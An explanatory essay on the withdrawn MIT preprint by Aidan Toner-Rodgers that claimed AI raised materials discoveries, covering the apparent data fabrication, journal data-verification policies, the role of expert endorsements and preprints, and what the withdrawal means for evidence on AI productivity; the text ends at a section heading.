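# Lessons from the withdrawn Toner-Rodgers paper for evidence on AI and productivity

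## What the paper claimed and why it was withdrawn

In late 2024 Aidan Toner-Rodgers, a doctoral student in economics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), circulated a paper called *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation*. He reported that a large US company had given its materials scientists an AI tool and that they had discovered far more new materials as a result. Economists and journalists quickly cited the paper as evidence that AI can speed up science. In May 2025 MIT disowned the paper in a public statement, *Assuring an accurate research record* (2025), and arXiv, the online repository that hosted the paper, withdrew the paper a few days later.

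The paper was a preprint, which its author had posted publicly before any journal had reviewed it. Withdrawing a preprint means marking it as no longer standing. The paper was withdrawn rather than retracted because "retraction" applies to papers that a journal has published.

### The experiment as Toner-Rodgers described it

The paper described the research and development lab of an unnamed company, with 1,018 scientists. The tool proposed candidate materials, and the scientists decided which were worth making and testing. Toner-Rodgers wrote that the company had introduced the tool through a randomised rollout, in which chance decides which workers or teams get a tool first. Most of the argument depended on this randomisation. When staff choose whether to use a new tool, the keenest or most able tend to adopt it first, so a later difference in output may be due more to the people than to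 the tool. When chance decides, the output of those still waiting shows roughly what the others would have produced without the tool, so the difference between the two groups measures its effect.

In the abstract, which the economics blog Marginal Revolution (2024) reproduced that November, Toner-Rodgers reported 44% more materials discovered, 39% more patent filings and a 17% rise in "downstream product innovation", by which he meant new product prototypes. If these figures were right, patent filings nearly kept pace with discoveries, while the number of prototypes per new material fell by about a fifth.

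He also reported that the extra materials were better and less like anything already known. The materials scientist Ben Shindel went through the measures behind this claim in *AI, Materials, and Fraud, Oh My!*, a May 2025 post on the blog The BS Detector. For quality, Toner-Rodgers said he had calculated how close each material's properties, such as band gap and refractive index, came to the values its makers were aiming for. For novelty, he said he had compared the positions of atoms in the new crystals with those in known materials, and had judged patents from their bigrams, which are pairs of adjacent words.

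The paper claimed that the gains went mostly to scientists who were already productive. It reported that output nearly doubled among the top researchers, while the bottom third saw little benefit. By those figures, a top scientist who used to find twice as many materials as a colleague in the bottom third would now find almost four times as many.

Toner-Rodgers explained this gap by a change in how the scientists spent their time. He used Claude 3.5, a language model, to classify their research tasks, and reported that AI had automated 57% of the work of generating ideas. That left the scientists with more of the work of judging the tool's suggestions. Those with good judgement picked out the promising candidates, and the others wasted effort testing ones that led nowhere. In the last month of the sample, which he left out of the main analysis, the company supposedly fired 3% of its researchers.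 He reported that scientists in the lowest quarter for judgement had a nearly 10% chance of being fired, compared with less than 2% for everyone else. He also reported that 82% of the scientists were less satisfied with their work.

If the experiment had been real, it would have filled a gap. Earlier studies of AI at work covered tasks such as writing and customer support, where workers produce something familiar faster or better. Toner-Rodgers claimed to have measured AI's effect on research itself in a large experiment. Economists care a great deal about research productivity, meaning the new ideas or discoveries produced per unit of research effort, because other people can build on a discovery, unlike a resolved customer complaint. *Recent AI paper cites evidence that AI positively impacts scientific R&D*, a commentary from the law firm Reed Smith, described the study as perhaps the first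 "real world" causal evidence that AI improves the results of research and development.

The paper also reported that more skilled workers gained more from AI in a large experiment, whereas some early studies had found that AI helped the less skilled most. Daniel (2025) wrote in *Will AI help or hurt workers?*, a short notice on an MIT website, that the research challenged both Daron Acemoglu, a sceptic about AI, and David Autor, an optimist, and that the two MIT economists had "raved about" it.

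Readers could not see the records behind the paper's claims. Toner-Rodgers presented them as proprietary firm data, a company's internal records that outsiders can see only with its permission. Researchers usually get that permission through a contract called a data-use agreement. Companies often ask for anonymity in return, so the missing company name did not in itself look odd.

### From the first talk to the withdrawal

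Toner-Rodgers presented the work at MIT in June 2024 and, in November, at a seminar of the National Bureau of Economic Research, a US organisation that shares economists' unfinished research with their colleagues through meetings and working papers. Written versions were circulating by then. The Reed Smith commentary cites one dated 6 November, and Stanford's *Aidan Toner-Rodgers*, an entry in a collection of misconduct cases, dates the paper 26 November.

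MIT said the paper was posted to arXiv in November 2024, but arXiv's own record lists December. The record is more reliable, and MIT probably gave the earlier date because drafts were already circulating.

Toner-Rodgers also submitted the paper to *The Quarterly Journal of Economics*, one of the most prestigious journals in the field. According to Shindel, writing in The BS Detector, Toner-Rodgers had announced on his website that he had received a "revise and resubmit", a journal's invitation to send back a changed version. Shindel took this to mean that the paper was probably well on its way to publication. He may be right, but an invitation to revise is not an acceptance, and the evidence for this one is Toner-Rodgers's own website. MIT wrote only that he had submitted the paper, and the news site Futurism reported in May 2025 that the journal was still reviewing it.

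On 5 January 2025 Charles Elkan, a computer scientist with experience in materials science, emailed Acemoglu and Autor to ask how the technology worked and how a lab he had never heard of could have made such gains. MIT posted its notice about their enthusiasm five days later, though the notice was about an interview they had already given to the *Wall Street Journal*.

On 31 January, the glass and ceramics maker Corning filed a complaint with the World Intellectual Property Organization, which handles disputes over domain names. Toner-Rodgers had registered a domain name that combined Corning's name with the word "research". A complaint about the use of a company's name does not by itself settle whether any data were genuine. Shindel, who came across the complaint in a tweet after drafting his post, suggested that Toner-Rodgers might have used the domain to produce emails or documents that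 seemed to come from Corning, but said this was a guess.

Acemoglu and Autor meanwhile took their own concerns to the responsible office at MIT, which carried out a confidential review in early February. The public heard nothing of the review for more than three months, and the paper kept its reputation during that time. The list of coverage at Stanford includes two documents from this period that refer to the paper, a 27 March report from the Congressional Research Service, which advises the US Congress, and a 1 April piece from the European Central Bank.

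MIT published its statement on 16 May 2025, and arXiv withdrew the paper on 20 May.

### What MIT said and what it kept confidential

The core of the statement is a letter to arXiv on behalf of MIT's Committee on Discipline. The committee wrote that MIT had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data", nor any in "the veracity of the research". This goes well beyond the usual criticism of an empirical paper. Economists often argue about validity, or whether the numbers measure what the researcher takes them to measure, but they rarely have to argue about provenance, the documented record of who collected a dataset, who released it and how it reached the researcher.

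The committee did not explain how it reached its conclusion, and it kept the outcome of its review confidential, citing student privacy laws and MIT policy. MIT did not name the author or the company, or state whether any experiment had taken place. The text does not contain the words "fraud" or "fabrication". MIT came closest to them when it explained why it had approached arXiv about a paper that no journal had reviewed. It cited the paper's prominence and called the request "a formal step it could take to mitigate the effects of misconduct". In the next sentence, MIT stated that the author was no longer there. Commentators connected the departure to the misconduct, but MIT did not do so explicitly.

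MIT was more forthcoming about procedure. The committee understood that only an author can ask arXiv to withdraw a paper. It had directed Toner-Rodgers to do so, but he had not. MIT therefore asked arXiv directly to mark the paper as withdrawn and said its presence there might violate arXiv's code of conduct. MIT also contacted *The Quarterly Journal of Economics* and, according to Futurism, asked the journal to drop the paper from consideration.

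Acemoglu and Autor, whom Toner-Rodgers had thanked in a footnote, also issued a statement, which repeated the committee's verdict on the data almost word for word. They said they were making it public because the paper, though unpublished, was influencing discussions and projections about AI's effects on science. They wrote that its findings "should not be relied on in academic or public discussions of these topics". Readers can follow this advice without knowing whether someone invented the data or nobody can trace them.

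Shindel went further on the same day, calling the work "entirely fraudulent" in The BS Detector. He thought it most plausible that the data were fabricated from the start, but acknowledged that he would be embarrassed if a real lab had supplied them. He based his judgement on reading the paper as a materials scientist and had no access to what the committee had seen, so his judgement cannot substitute for the findings that MIT withheld.

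### The later investigation and the author's own account

Six months later, Dugan and Lahart investigated the question MIT had left open and reported in the *Wall Street Journal* (November 2025) that the study appears to have been invented. Corning and 3M both denied running the experiment or sharing data with Toner-Rodgers.

The strength of the denials as evidence depends on how many companies could have been the one in the paper. Few US companies employ a thousand people to discover materials, so there cannot be many candidates. Shindel, with some help from chatbots, had listed four that might fit (3M, DuPont, Dow and Corning). He thought none of them a good match, especially as 32% of the scientists in the paper supposedly worked on metals and alloys. The denials from 3M and Corning leave DuPont, Dow and perhaps a company he overlooked. Corning's denial counts for more than 3M's, however,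 because the domain name ties Toner-Rodgers to Corning more firmly than an outsider's guess does.

Toner-Rodgers gave fellow students a different account, telling them that the data were real but that he had faked the data-use agreement.

If that were true, he would have deceived his university about a company's permission, but the data could still come from real scientists using a real tool. MIT's public wording does not exclude this, because a university could lack confidence in the provenance of data whether they were invented or were real but came with a forged contract. The *Journal*'s finding is harder to reconcile with his version, and so are the denials, unless the records came from some other company.

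Even if Toner-Rodgers's account is true, it does little to support the results. When data are anonymous, a data-use agreement may be the only document that ties them to an actual company. Once he had admitted to faking the agreement, someone else had to vouch for the data, either the company that ran the experiment or a person there who had supplied the records. Corning and 3M, the two companies that have answered publicly, say they neither ran the experiment nor supplied the records.

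## How economists check company data that others cannot see

Readers may doubt three things about a paper built on company records. The first is provenance, or whether the data exist and come from where the author says. The second is reproducibility, or whether the same data and code give the published results. The third is plausibility, or whether the results could be true, given what people know about such companies, the technology and how much one researcher can do in a year. Economics journals mostly check reproducibility, and a fabricated dataset can easily pass that test.

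A researcher who wanted to show that an AI tool raises discoveries by 44% could fill a spreadsheet with 1,018 invented scientists, give each a random number of discoveries, and multiply that number by 1.44 for those who supposedly had the tool. Code comparing the two groups would then show a rise of about 44%. A journal's staff would get the same figure if they ran the same code on the same spreadsheet. They would confirm that the published tables match the spreadsheet without checking whether the data came from the company.

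Some journals openly accept made-up data when authors cannot publish the real data. At the *Journal of Political Economy* (JPE), these authors may give the journal temporary access to their data or supply a synthetic dataset, so that the code runs even if the results differ from those in the paper. This is a sensible way to let later readers try the code, but a successful run on synthetic data is evidence only about the code.

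### What journals require when data are confidential

The American Economic Association, which publishes the *American Economic Review*, requires authors who cannot share their data to publish their code, keep the data for at least five years, help anyone who tries to replicate the work, and state publicly where the data came from and whom to contact. These rules are in its *Data and Code Availability Policy*, last revised in February 2026. An offer to supply data "upon request" is generally not enough if the authors decide who gets the data.

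Some of this is impossible if a company insists on anonymity. The editors can then relax the rules, but before the paper is finally accepted, the author must still reveal the source of the data to the AEA's data editor, who checks data and code for the association's journals.

The AEA Data Editor's *What to do when you have private, even anonymous data* (2026) describes how he checks access to such data. The data editor may sign a non-disclosure agreement covering the company's name. He usually contacts the company directly, often by video or phone, and independently verifies the identity of the person he speaks to. He asks whether the authors had access to the data, how they got it, whether others could get it and why the company wants to stay anonymous. He keeps no record of the company's identity. He then gives his opinion to the editor handling the paper, who decides whether to go ahead.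 If the journal publishes the paper, a footnote states that the data editor verified the data-use agreement and the access.

These calls check where the data came from. The AEA also commits, in the FAQ for its *Data and Code Availability Policy*, to run authors' code before acceptance, within reasonable limits, and compare the output with the article. It acknowledges that it can't always do this when access to the data is restricted. Referees are still mostly responsible for judging whether the data are plausible, although the data editor may also check a dataset's content against public information.

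Toner-Rodgers sent his paper to the *Quarterly Journal of Economics*, which has a much shorter policy. The *QJE Data Policy*, which adopts text from the *American Economic Review*, requires authors to provide data and code after acceptance and to say in the cover letter if their data are proprietary. It does not require anyone to confirm the source with the company. Editors can ask for more than the policy requires, and what they asked of Toner-Rodgers is not public. By his own account, he had only been invited to revise the paper, so the policy did not yet require him to provide data and code.

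If Toner-Rodgers had submitted the paper to an AEA journal under the current rules, he would eventually have had to name a company, and the data editor would probably have called it. Corning and 3M have both denied any involvement, so a call to either should have stopped the paper.

There is little evidence that the AEA's disclosure rule was a response to this case. The AEA's *Previous Data and Code Availability Policy*, in force from September 2020 to January 2024, lacked the clause about telling the data editor the source, so the association added it later. When Peter Rousseau, the AEA's secretary-treasurer, announced the latest revision to members in *Call for Papers and Other Announcements* (February 2026), he did not mention Toner-Rodgers and described the revision as clarifying archival requirements and the conditions for adjusting them.

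### Whether the results could be true

Readers of the preprint could not contact the company or analyze the data, so they had to judge whether the story made sense. In *An MIT Student Awed Top Economists With His AI Study*, Dugan and Lahart contrast economics, which had largely escaped such scandals, with materials science, where a celebrated finding on room-temperature superconductivity collapsed in 2023. Economics is at a disadvantage in checking such claims because outsiders cannot repeat an experiment inside an unnamed company, whereas other laboratories can try to make a claimed superconductor and measure it.

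Elkan, the computer scientist who wrote to Acemoglu and Autor, thought the tool sounded too good for the date when the company had supposedly deployed it. He was also puzzled that the company had kept quiet, and told Dugan and Lahart that a company with such valuable software "should be boasting about it". The only US materials companies he knew of with large numbers of scientists were 3M and Corning. The silence proves little by itself, since companies often hide useful methods from competitors. But patent applications normally become public after about eighteen months, so a 39% rise in filings by a thousand scientists should eventually be visible in one company's patent record.

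Shindel found the company itself implausible. He wrote in The BS Detector that even at the largest firms, only a small fraction of research staff look for new materials, and few firms spread that work across fields as far apart as biomaterials and metal alloys. The paper's lab had teams of similar size doing similar tasks, all tracked with the same measures, which struck him as an economics student's idea of a research lab. He also asked why a company would run a randomised trial on its own staff and then give the results to a first-year doctoral student instead of publishing them. A real company could be unusual in any one of these ways, but this one would have to be unusual in all of them.

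Shindel's objections to the measurements are harder to answer. Toner-Rodgers pooled his novelty scores, supposedly based on the positions of atoms, across every kind of material. A new alloy resembles older alloys to a different degree than a new polymer resembles older polymers, so the same score means different things for each. A researcher would have to put the scores on a common scale before combining them, and Toner-Rodgers described no way of doing so. Glass is an even more basic problem, because its atoms have no repeating crystal structure to compare. Shindel also noticed that the spread of scores closely resembled a graph in a drug study that Toner-Rodgers had cited. He argued that this pattern might make sense for drugs but not for such a broad range of materials.

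The quality measure had a similar problem because it treated each target as a single number. Some properties, such as electrical resistance, vary by many powers of ten, so their raw distance from the target can dominate an average. Labs also often want a material that lasts longer, costs less or is easier to make, qualities that are hard to reduce to one number.

A referee needed to know something about materials to make these criticisms. Shindel thought the editors of an economics journal might well have missed the problems. The materials chemist Robert Palgrave was sceptical when the paper first appeared, mostly because novelty in materials is hard to define. A journal can get this kind of check by asking one materials scientist to review the paper alongside the economists.

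Stuart Buck, who runs a US organisation that campaigns for better science policy, raised questions that required no such expertise months before MIT disowned the paper. In the Good Science Project's *Academic Culture and Fraud* (2025), he recalls asking whether a first-year graduate student had time to classify 3,000 sets of lab notes by hand in several unfamiliar technical fields. He also asked whether even Raj Chetty, a Harvard economist known for very large data projects, had ever done so much fieldwork and coding in one year without co-authors or research assistants.

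Dates that came out later make the workload look even less believable. According to Dugan and Lahart, Toner-Rodgers told friends near the end of his first semester, in late 2023, that he might be able to get the data. He had a draft by April 2024, so he would have had about four months, while taking classes, to negotiate access with a large company, learn how its records worked and analyse them. Outside readers could not have known this timetable, but people in his department could have worked it out.

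Shindel was also suspicious because every measure of output rose, and every rise was statistically significant. Such clean results are weaker evidence than his points about materials, because a large effect in a large sample will often be significant on many measures, and even in genuine papers researchers tend to give their clearest results the most space.

### Errors in the tables and between drafts

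Some of the paper's mistakes required only a calculator to find. In one appendix table, Toner-Rodgers reported an estimate of 0.195 with a standard error of 0.105. The standard error measures how much an estimate would typically vary by chance from one sample to another, and dividing the estimate by it gives the z-score:

z = 0.195 / 0.105 ≈ 1.86

If the true effect were zero, chance would produce a z-score at least this far from zero, in either direction, about 6% of the time. The p-value is about 0.06, so the result is not significant at the usual 5% level. But Toner-Rodgers marked it with stars for significance at the 1% level, which requires a z-score of about 2.58. Rounding cannot explain the gap, since the most favourable unrounded figures give a z-score of only 1.87. With that standard error, the estimate would have had to be about 0.27 to be significant at the 1% level.

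Another table had an estimate of 0.024 with a standard error of 0.015. That gives a z-score of 1.6 and a p-value of about 0.11, yet he marked it as significant at the 5% level. He also understated the significance of some estimates that lay more than ten standard errors from zero, giving them stars that implied they had not reached the 1% level.

The errors run in both directions, so a wish to exaggerate does not explain them well. Statistical software usually calculates significance stars from the same numbers it prints, so someone may have typed or edited these tables by hand. Honest researchers also edit tables by hand, and sometimes leave old stars beside new estimates.

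The statistician who pointed out these errors after MIT's statement admitted that he might not have noticed any problem if he had been sent the paper with no reason to doubt it. If he had spotted the errors as a referee, he wrote, he would have reported them, Toner-Rodgers could have corrected the numbers, and he would still not have suspected the data. Peer review is designed to help authors improve their papers, and it also helps those who have invented their data.

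The AEA has since adopted a tool that might catch such slips. Rousseau (2026), in *Annual Elections and Other Announcements*, told members that AEA journals would use Refine, an AI-assisted checker, to look for technical mistakes in papers that have been invited for revision or are close to that stage. Authors see the comments and choose which to act on. This should reduce the number of incorrect significance stars in print, but Refine does not verify where the data came from, and its comments would also help a fabricator fix technical mistakes.

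The most telling inconsistency was between two drafts that the public had not seen. Dugan and Lahart found that the number of research teams fell from 421 in the April 2024 draft to 221 in the September 2024 draft. The share of idea generation that Toner-Rodgers attributed to AI also fell, from "more than three-quarters" to 57%.

A new way of classifying tasks could easily change the share of ideas, but not the number of teams, which is a basic fact about the company. If both drafts covered 1,018 scientists, the average team grew from about 2.4 people to 4.6 between them. Toner-Rodgers might have redefined a team or dropped some teams from the sample, but either change would have needed an explanation. It would also have affected the statistics, because when a company randomly assigns a tool to whole teams, the precision of the results depends heavily on the number of teams.

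A supervisor who had both drafts could have asked about this without knowing any materials science. Autor would not tell the reporters whether he had seen the earlier version, but said that "these are legitimate questions".

### What could have caught it

Buck wants economists to ask where the data came from in every study that uses a private company's records. He compares this to a mortgage application, where the bank asks every borrower where the down payment came from, so nobody needs to take the question as an accusation. The AEA, under its policy on illegally acquired data, instead expects authors to show that a third party obtained the data lawfully when there are reasonable grounds for suspicion, so anyone who receives that request knows that somebody is suspicious.

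Routine questions take little effort, and a colleague can ask them long before a journal gets involved. But Toner-Rodgers had an answer ready. He told fellow students, and later the *Wall Street Journal*, that he had heard about the experiment from an old classmate who worked at the company. He even complained about the "nightmarish process of getting the data". The question Buck recommends would probably have produced the same story, so it helps only if someone then checks the answer.

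MIT's economics professors have discussed inspecting raw data in graduate students' papers, Dugan and Lahart report. A parallel from behavioural research, which commentators on this case have not drawn, suggests what inspection can achieve. Data Colada, a blog that examines published research for signs of bad data, found anomalies in the spreadsheets behind two studies. The bloggers believed they could examine the data thanks to one of the co-authors, Klaus Wertenbroch, who as far as they knew had never had access to it himself. Having a co-author evidently does not guarantee that a second person has looked at a paper's data.

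Inspecting the raw records would have made Toner-Rodgers's task harder, because anyone inventing them has to make thousands of details agree, including who belonged to which team, when people joined or left, and which discovery led to which patent. Changing the number of teams from 421 to 221 without leaving a trace would also have been harder. But inspection takes hours of a supervisor's time, a genuine data-use agreement may forbid the student from showing the records to anyone, and a careful fabricator can still produce a convincing file.

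Getting the data directly from the company would deal with the last problem. In its guidance on restricted data, the office of the AEA Data Editor asks authors for the details needed to request the data independently from the provider.

Direct confirmation from the company seems the best of these remedies, because it doesn't depend on the author's word. The AEA's procedure protects companies' anonymity fairly well, since only the data editor needs to learn the name. Some companies may refuse even a confidential call, and honest researchers would then lose papers. That is a serious drawback, but without the company's confirmation a journal would have to take a great deal on trust.

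Such calls would take little work, far less than rerunning every paper's code. The AEA Data Editor counted five papers with anonymous providers in twelve months. The lab that carries out the association's checks handles about 400 articles a year, according to the Data Editor's *Impacts of AEA Data Editing*, so roughly one in eighty would need a call.

A more serious objection is that an author could forge the evidence. Toner-Rodgers admitted faking the data-use agreement and had registered the domain name, so an editor who asked only for a signed contract, or wrote to an address he supplied, might have received a satisfactory reply. The checker therefore has to find the company's contact details independently and reach someone with authority over the data, since a friend of the author on the staff could vouch for false claims. The AEA Data Editor acknowledges that there are probably ways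 to game the process and keeps some of the checks secret.

Buck opposes new bureaucracy like institutional review boards, the committees that approve research on human subjects, because he thinks it would slow everyone down and probably would not deter real fraudsters. He is right that forms would not deter them, since someone willing to forge a contract would also sign a false declaration. A phone call to the company is different because the author does not supply the answer, and at the AEA it affects only a handful of papers a year.

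Newer rules on experiments would have helped less. Since January 2026 the Econometric Society, which publishes several leading economics journals, has required researchers to register experiments and surveys and submit detailed materials with the paper. The AEA already requires registration of randomised trials. Registration makes it harder to change a hypothesis after seeing the results, but the researcher writes the entry, so it is weak evidence that a company took part. Toner-Rodgers also claimed to have learned of the experiment from someone at the company. A researcher who arrives after a trial has begun has an obvious reason to ask for an exemption.

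Even a perfect check by the journal would have come late. The American Economic Association lets authors wait until final acceptance to name their data source, and by then a preprint may have been circulating for years. This paper never reached that stage. Toner-Rodgers's supervisors could have called the company he said had supplied the data before he presented the work to anyone outside MIT.

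## What the preprint, the endorsements and the press coverage did

Readers outside MIT did not know the company's name and could not call it, so they relied on people who seemed able to check. At the end of 2024, Acemoglu and Autor, two of the best-known economists in the field, praised the paper in the *Wall Street Journal* (Lahart 2024, *New Study Shows AI Made Some Workers More Productive*). Acemoglu, who had just won a Nobel Prize, called the research "fantastic", and Autor said he was "floored".

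### How the paper became well known

The paper had a following, and coverage in *Nature*, before Toner-Rodgers posted it to arXiv in December 2024. He gave his first talk at MIT when a slot opened up in a lunchtime series where more experienced doctoral students usually spoke. About two dozen students and professors came, including Acemoglu. The November seminar at the National Bureau of Economic Research also went well, according to Dugan and Lahart. That month the economist Tyler Cowen shared the abstract on Marginal Revolution. *Nature* covered the paper in its news pages a few weeks later. Best of AI's *Huge randomized trial of AI boosts discovery* (2024), an aggregator's summary of what appears to be that story, is dated 9 December.

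More coverage followed in January, after Elkan had privately emailed the two professors. The paper was the subject of The Atlantic's podcast episode *The Scientist vs. the Machine* (2025), and the Freakonomics podcast listed it among the sources for *Is San Francisco a Failed State?* (2025). NPR's economics programme Planet Money cited it in a newsletter. Member stations republished the newsletter, for example New Hampshire Public Radio as *What America's top economists are saying about AI and inequality* (2025).

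Planet Money's newsletter paired the paper with a randomised trial in Kenya that gave entrepreneurs an AI mentor. Strong performers did about 20% better with its advice, and weak ones about 10% worse. The newsletter called the Kenyan research a "working paper", but described Toner-Rodgers's paper as a "recent study" by an "MIT economist". It did not indicate that he was a student or that no journal had accepted his work. Readers could easily have concluded that two separate experiments had found the same pattern.

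The longest retelling, Quanta Magazine's *What Happens When AI Starts To Ask the Questions?* (2025), came out on 30 April 2025 and described the experiment as fact. It said Toner-Rodgers had a "rare opportunity" to study the experiment in 2022 as a doctoral student at MIT, but he did not arrive there until 2023. In the article, the computer scientist Jennifer Listgarten suggested that the company's scientists had become unhappy because they had lost their autonomy and felt like technicians carrying out a machine's ideas. Her explanation is sensible, but if the *Journal*'s later investigation is right, there were no unhappy scientists.

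### What the praise was worth

Economists can admire a paper's question, design and results without seeing the underlying records, but many readers seem to have assumed that the experts who praised this paper had checked it. Neither professor mentioned the data in the remarks that Lahart quoted. Futurism reported that the two could not resolve Elkan's questions on their own in January. This suggests that they had not checked where the data came from, since either of them would probably have had some answers if he had spoken to the company.

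The readers' assumption was still reasonable. Toner-Rodgers had pitched the project to Autor in the spring of 2024, and an outsider would expect a mentor to know which company was involved.

The other signs of approval were weaker. Toner-Rodgers thanked 21 people and the participants in two seminars in a footnote, but authors write such footnotes themselves, and someone they thank may only have commented on a slide. The only evidence that *The Quarterly Journal of Economics* had invited him to revise the paper was also his own statement.

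Nor did the endorsements add up as they seemed to. In probability theory, an endorsement changes the odds that the data are real by this ratio:

P(endorsement, if the data are real) / P(endorsement, if the data are invented)

Suppose five experts each check a study independently, and each is three times as likely to praise a real study as an invented one. If all five praise it, the odds that it is real rise by a factor of 243 (3⁵). If only one checks it and the other four repeat that expert's opinion, the odds only triple. If all five judge only the manuscript, they will praise a skilful fake about as readily as a genuine paper, so their praise is almost no evidence that the data are real, however many experts join in. The public record of this paper looks most like the last case, since the seminars, the professors' remarks and the news stories were all based on what Toner-Rodgers had written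 or told people.

The paper's findings went against what the two professors had expected or hoped, so the common explanation for such mistakes, that people believe what they want to believe, doesn't fit them very well. Acemoglu doubted that AI would do much for productivity, but the paper reported a huge gain. Autor hoped that AI would help less skilled workers catch up, but the paper reported that the best scientists pulled further ahead. Lahart wrote that neither man was changing his mind about AI.

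However, the results partly matched what each of them expected, since Acemoglu feared that AI would widen inequality and Autor thought it could raise productivity. A finding that partly contradicts both sides of a debate can also seem more trustworthy, because it doesn't look designed to please either. Dugan and Lahart also point to the strong demand for data in a field with little peer-reviewed research. Badly wanting data on AI at work may have made economists easier to persuade than wanting a particular answer would have.

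Other readers did not question the paper because its main result sounded ordinary. Shindel, who later criticized it in detail in The BS Detector, saw the press coverage at the time but did not read the paper. He found it unsurprising that researchers with AI tools would get more done.

### Whether preprints were to blame

Because the paper was a preprint, Toner-Rodgers could present journalists with a claimed 44% rise in discoveries before any referee had approved the paper. The claim had been circulating for about six months by the time MIT disowned the paper. Someone who heard it on a podcast in January could not easily have learned that the evidence was unreviewed unless the presenter mentioned it.

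arXiv had little to do with how widely the paper spread, because the seminars, Cowen's post and the story in *Nature* all came before Toner-Rodgers posted it there. Economists routinely share drafts long before a journal accepts them, so stricter screening by arXiv would have changed little. To keep the claims from spreading, economists would have had to stop discussing unreviewed work in public.

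That would have had a serious drawback in this case, because the paper's circulation also brought it to Elkan, a computer scientist at a different university. He received it by email around December and wrote to the professors about a week after the *Journal* published its story. An economics journal would probably have sent the manuscript in confidence to a few economists, and Elkan might not have seen it until it was in print.

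Shindel thinks the paper would have passed peer review, and then embarrassed the journal, if it had not attracted so much attention. He is probably right, because reviewers usually assume that the data exist and look for faults in the analysis, which an author can then fix. But he cannot know, since a suspicious referee could have asked the editors to confirm the source of the data.

Releasing the paper as a preprint seems to have done more good than harm. It spread a false impression for months, but confidential review could well have given the same claims a top journal's approval. Journalists could have prevented some of the harm by reporting that no journal had accepted the paper and by asking who besides the author had seen the data.

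### Why doubts travelled slowly

Before Elkan, the materials chemist Robert Palgrave had voiced doubts in December, and Stuart Buck had asked questions in public. In his post for the Good Science Project, Buck describes a "whisper network" of people who privately distrusted the paper. Others had told him in 2024 that even asking questions was a breach of etiquette, because it might imply fraud.

Buck does not name these people, and after a scandal it is easy to remember having been suspicious. But an applied economist gave a similar account in a comment on Shindel's post. The economist recalled skimming the paper and noticing that the company had too many researchers and that the project was too much work for one author. The economist also remembered envying what MIT students could do, and did not mention telling anyone about either problem.

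The etiquette against voicing suspicions of fraud exists because a rumour can ruin a young researcher who has done nothing wrong, and most surprising results are not fabricated. But when everyone keeps quiet, each doubter sees only colleagues who seem convinced and may conclude that the mistake is their own. Several people with modest doubts could have made a strong case together if they had known about one another.

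Elkan had less to lose than a junior economist would have, and he wrote directly to the two people best placed to act. Acemoglu and Autor deserve credit for their response. Though they had praised the paper in a national newspaper days earlier, they looked into a stranger's questions rather than ignoring them or letting the student answer. They took the matter to MIT within about a month and later put their names to a statement disowning the work. Autor told the *Journal* that the affair was "more than just embarrassing" and "heartbreaking". Their earlier praise had helped give the paper its authority, so their public reversal was the correction most likely to reach its readers.

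### The months of silence

Toner-Rodgers kept promoting the paper during the roughly fourteen weeks between the start of MIT's confidential review and its public statement. The Materials Research Society listed him as a speaker at an online workshop on 5 and 6 March (MRS, 2025), and he spoke on the first day. On 27 March his paper featured in Innovation Growth Lab's *Experimentation Webinar Series* (2025), which was meant to help researchers learn from recent randomised trials and avoid common pitfalls. Neither audience had any public warning, nor did readers of *Quanta Magazine*'s article at the end of April.

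There are good reasons to keep such a review confidential. A student who is cleared should not have to explain the accusation in every later job application, and investigators may get more candid answers in private.

In May, MIT told the public that it had no confidence in the data, without naming the student or revealing the outcome of the review, so the privacy rules it cited did not prevent a public warning. MIT could perhaps have published a similar warning earlier, but it has not said when it reached its conclusion, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the delay was avoidable. A notice in February that the data were under review would have warned the organisers of both March events, but it would also have identified Toner-Rodgers, the paper's only author, before anyone had established the facts.

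A warning in February would therefore have been hard to justify unless MIT already had strong evidence. But once MIT had decided it did not trust the data, it had much less reason to stay silent. A short statement about the paper would then have protected readers and done little further harm to the student, who was going to face the same statement eventually.

### Withdrawal, comments and corrections

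MIT attributed part of the difficulty to arXiv, which it understood to accept withdrawal requests only from authors. According to the arXiv guide *Withdrawing an article*, the author logs in to their own account, chooses the paper from a list of articles they own, fills in a form and gives a reason, which arXiv displays publicly. This protects researchers from rivals who might try to get their work taken down, but it works poorly when an author refuses to cooperate.

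arXiv can also act on its own to withdraw a paper that violates its policies, and it did so four days after MIT's statement. MIT has not published the date of its letter or of its instruction to Toner-Rodgers, so arXiv's procedure may have delayed the withdrawal by more than four days. According to the editor's note that The Atlantic added to its podcast episode, arXiv cited concerns about the validity of the data and "incomplete Institutional Review Board requirements". A university can normally check its own files for a review board's approval, without help from an unnamed company.

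When a paper is withdrawn from arXiv, a new version marked as withdrawn usually becomes the default page, with the reason but no download. Earlier versions remain available in full, which is useful to anyone who wants to study what went wrong. People who saved the file earlier or know the result only from the news are unlikely to see the withdrawal notice.

Shindel proposes that arXiv let readers comment on preprints. He suspects that some materials scientist saw through the paper but had no quick way to tell the economists who were discussing it. A comment on the preprint explaining why the novelty scores made no sense might have reached them. It would also have avoided the problem of etiquette that Buck describes, since a reader can question a measurement without accusing anyone of fraud.

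The proposal is worth trying, though comments would not guarantee that problems are caught. None of the readers who commented on Cowen's Marginal Revolution post spotted the problem, but they were responding to an abstract on an economics blog, so this is weak evidence about what specialists would do with a full paper. A bigger difficulty is that arXiv would need people to remove abuse and unfounded accusations. Its moderators are volunteers who do not give authors feedback on their work.

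Some outlets that had spread the claims later corrected them. Quanta Magazine left its article intact but added editor's notes and put asterisks beside six passages that depended on the paper, so readers can see which parts of the argument to discount. Innovation Growth Lab removed its recording and explained why. In August 2026, the copy of the Planet Money newsletter on New Hampshire Public Radio's website still presented the findings without a correction.

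## What the withdrawal means for evidence on AI in science and for growth forecasts

The paper's withdrawal removes support for the claim that AI greatly raises research output, but it does not support the opposite claim. Suppose that in October 2024 a reader thought it as likely as not that AI would greatly raise the output of a large research lab, then read the paper and put the probability at 80%. The reader's odds moved from 1:1 to 4:1, which means they treated the results as four times as likely to appear if the claim was true as if it was false. If nobody can vouch for the data, the results are about equally likely either way, so the odds return to 1:1 and the probability to 50%. The probability should not fall to 20%, because a person can make up a 44% gain just as easily whether or not AI helps scientists.

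The affair is probably only very weak evidence against real gains from AI. Someone could argue that a student would not have needed to make up data if such gains were easy to find. But the hard part of such a study is getting access to a company's records, whether or not they show gains.

Belief also does not have to return to exactly its 2024 level, because other evidence has arrived since. Starting from even odds, if a sound and unrelated study doubled the odds, they would now be 2:1, or 67%. Combined with the withdrawn paper, that study would have given 8:1, or 89%.

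### The claims that lost support

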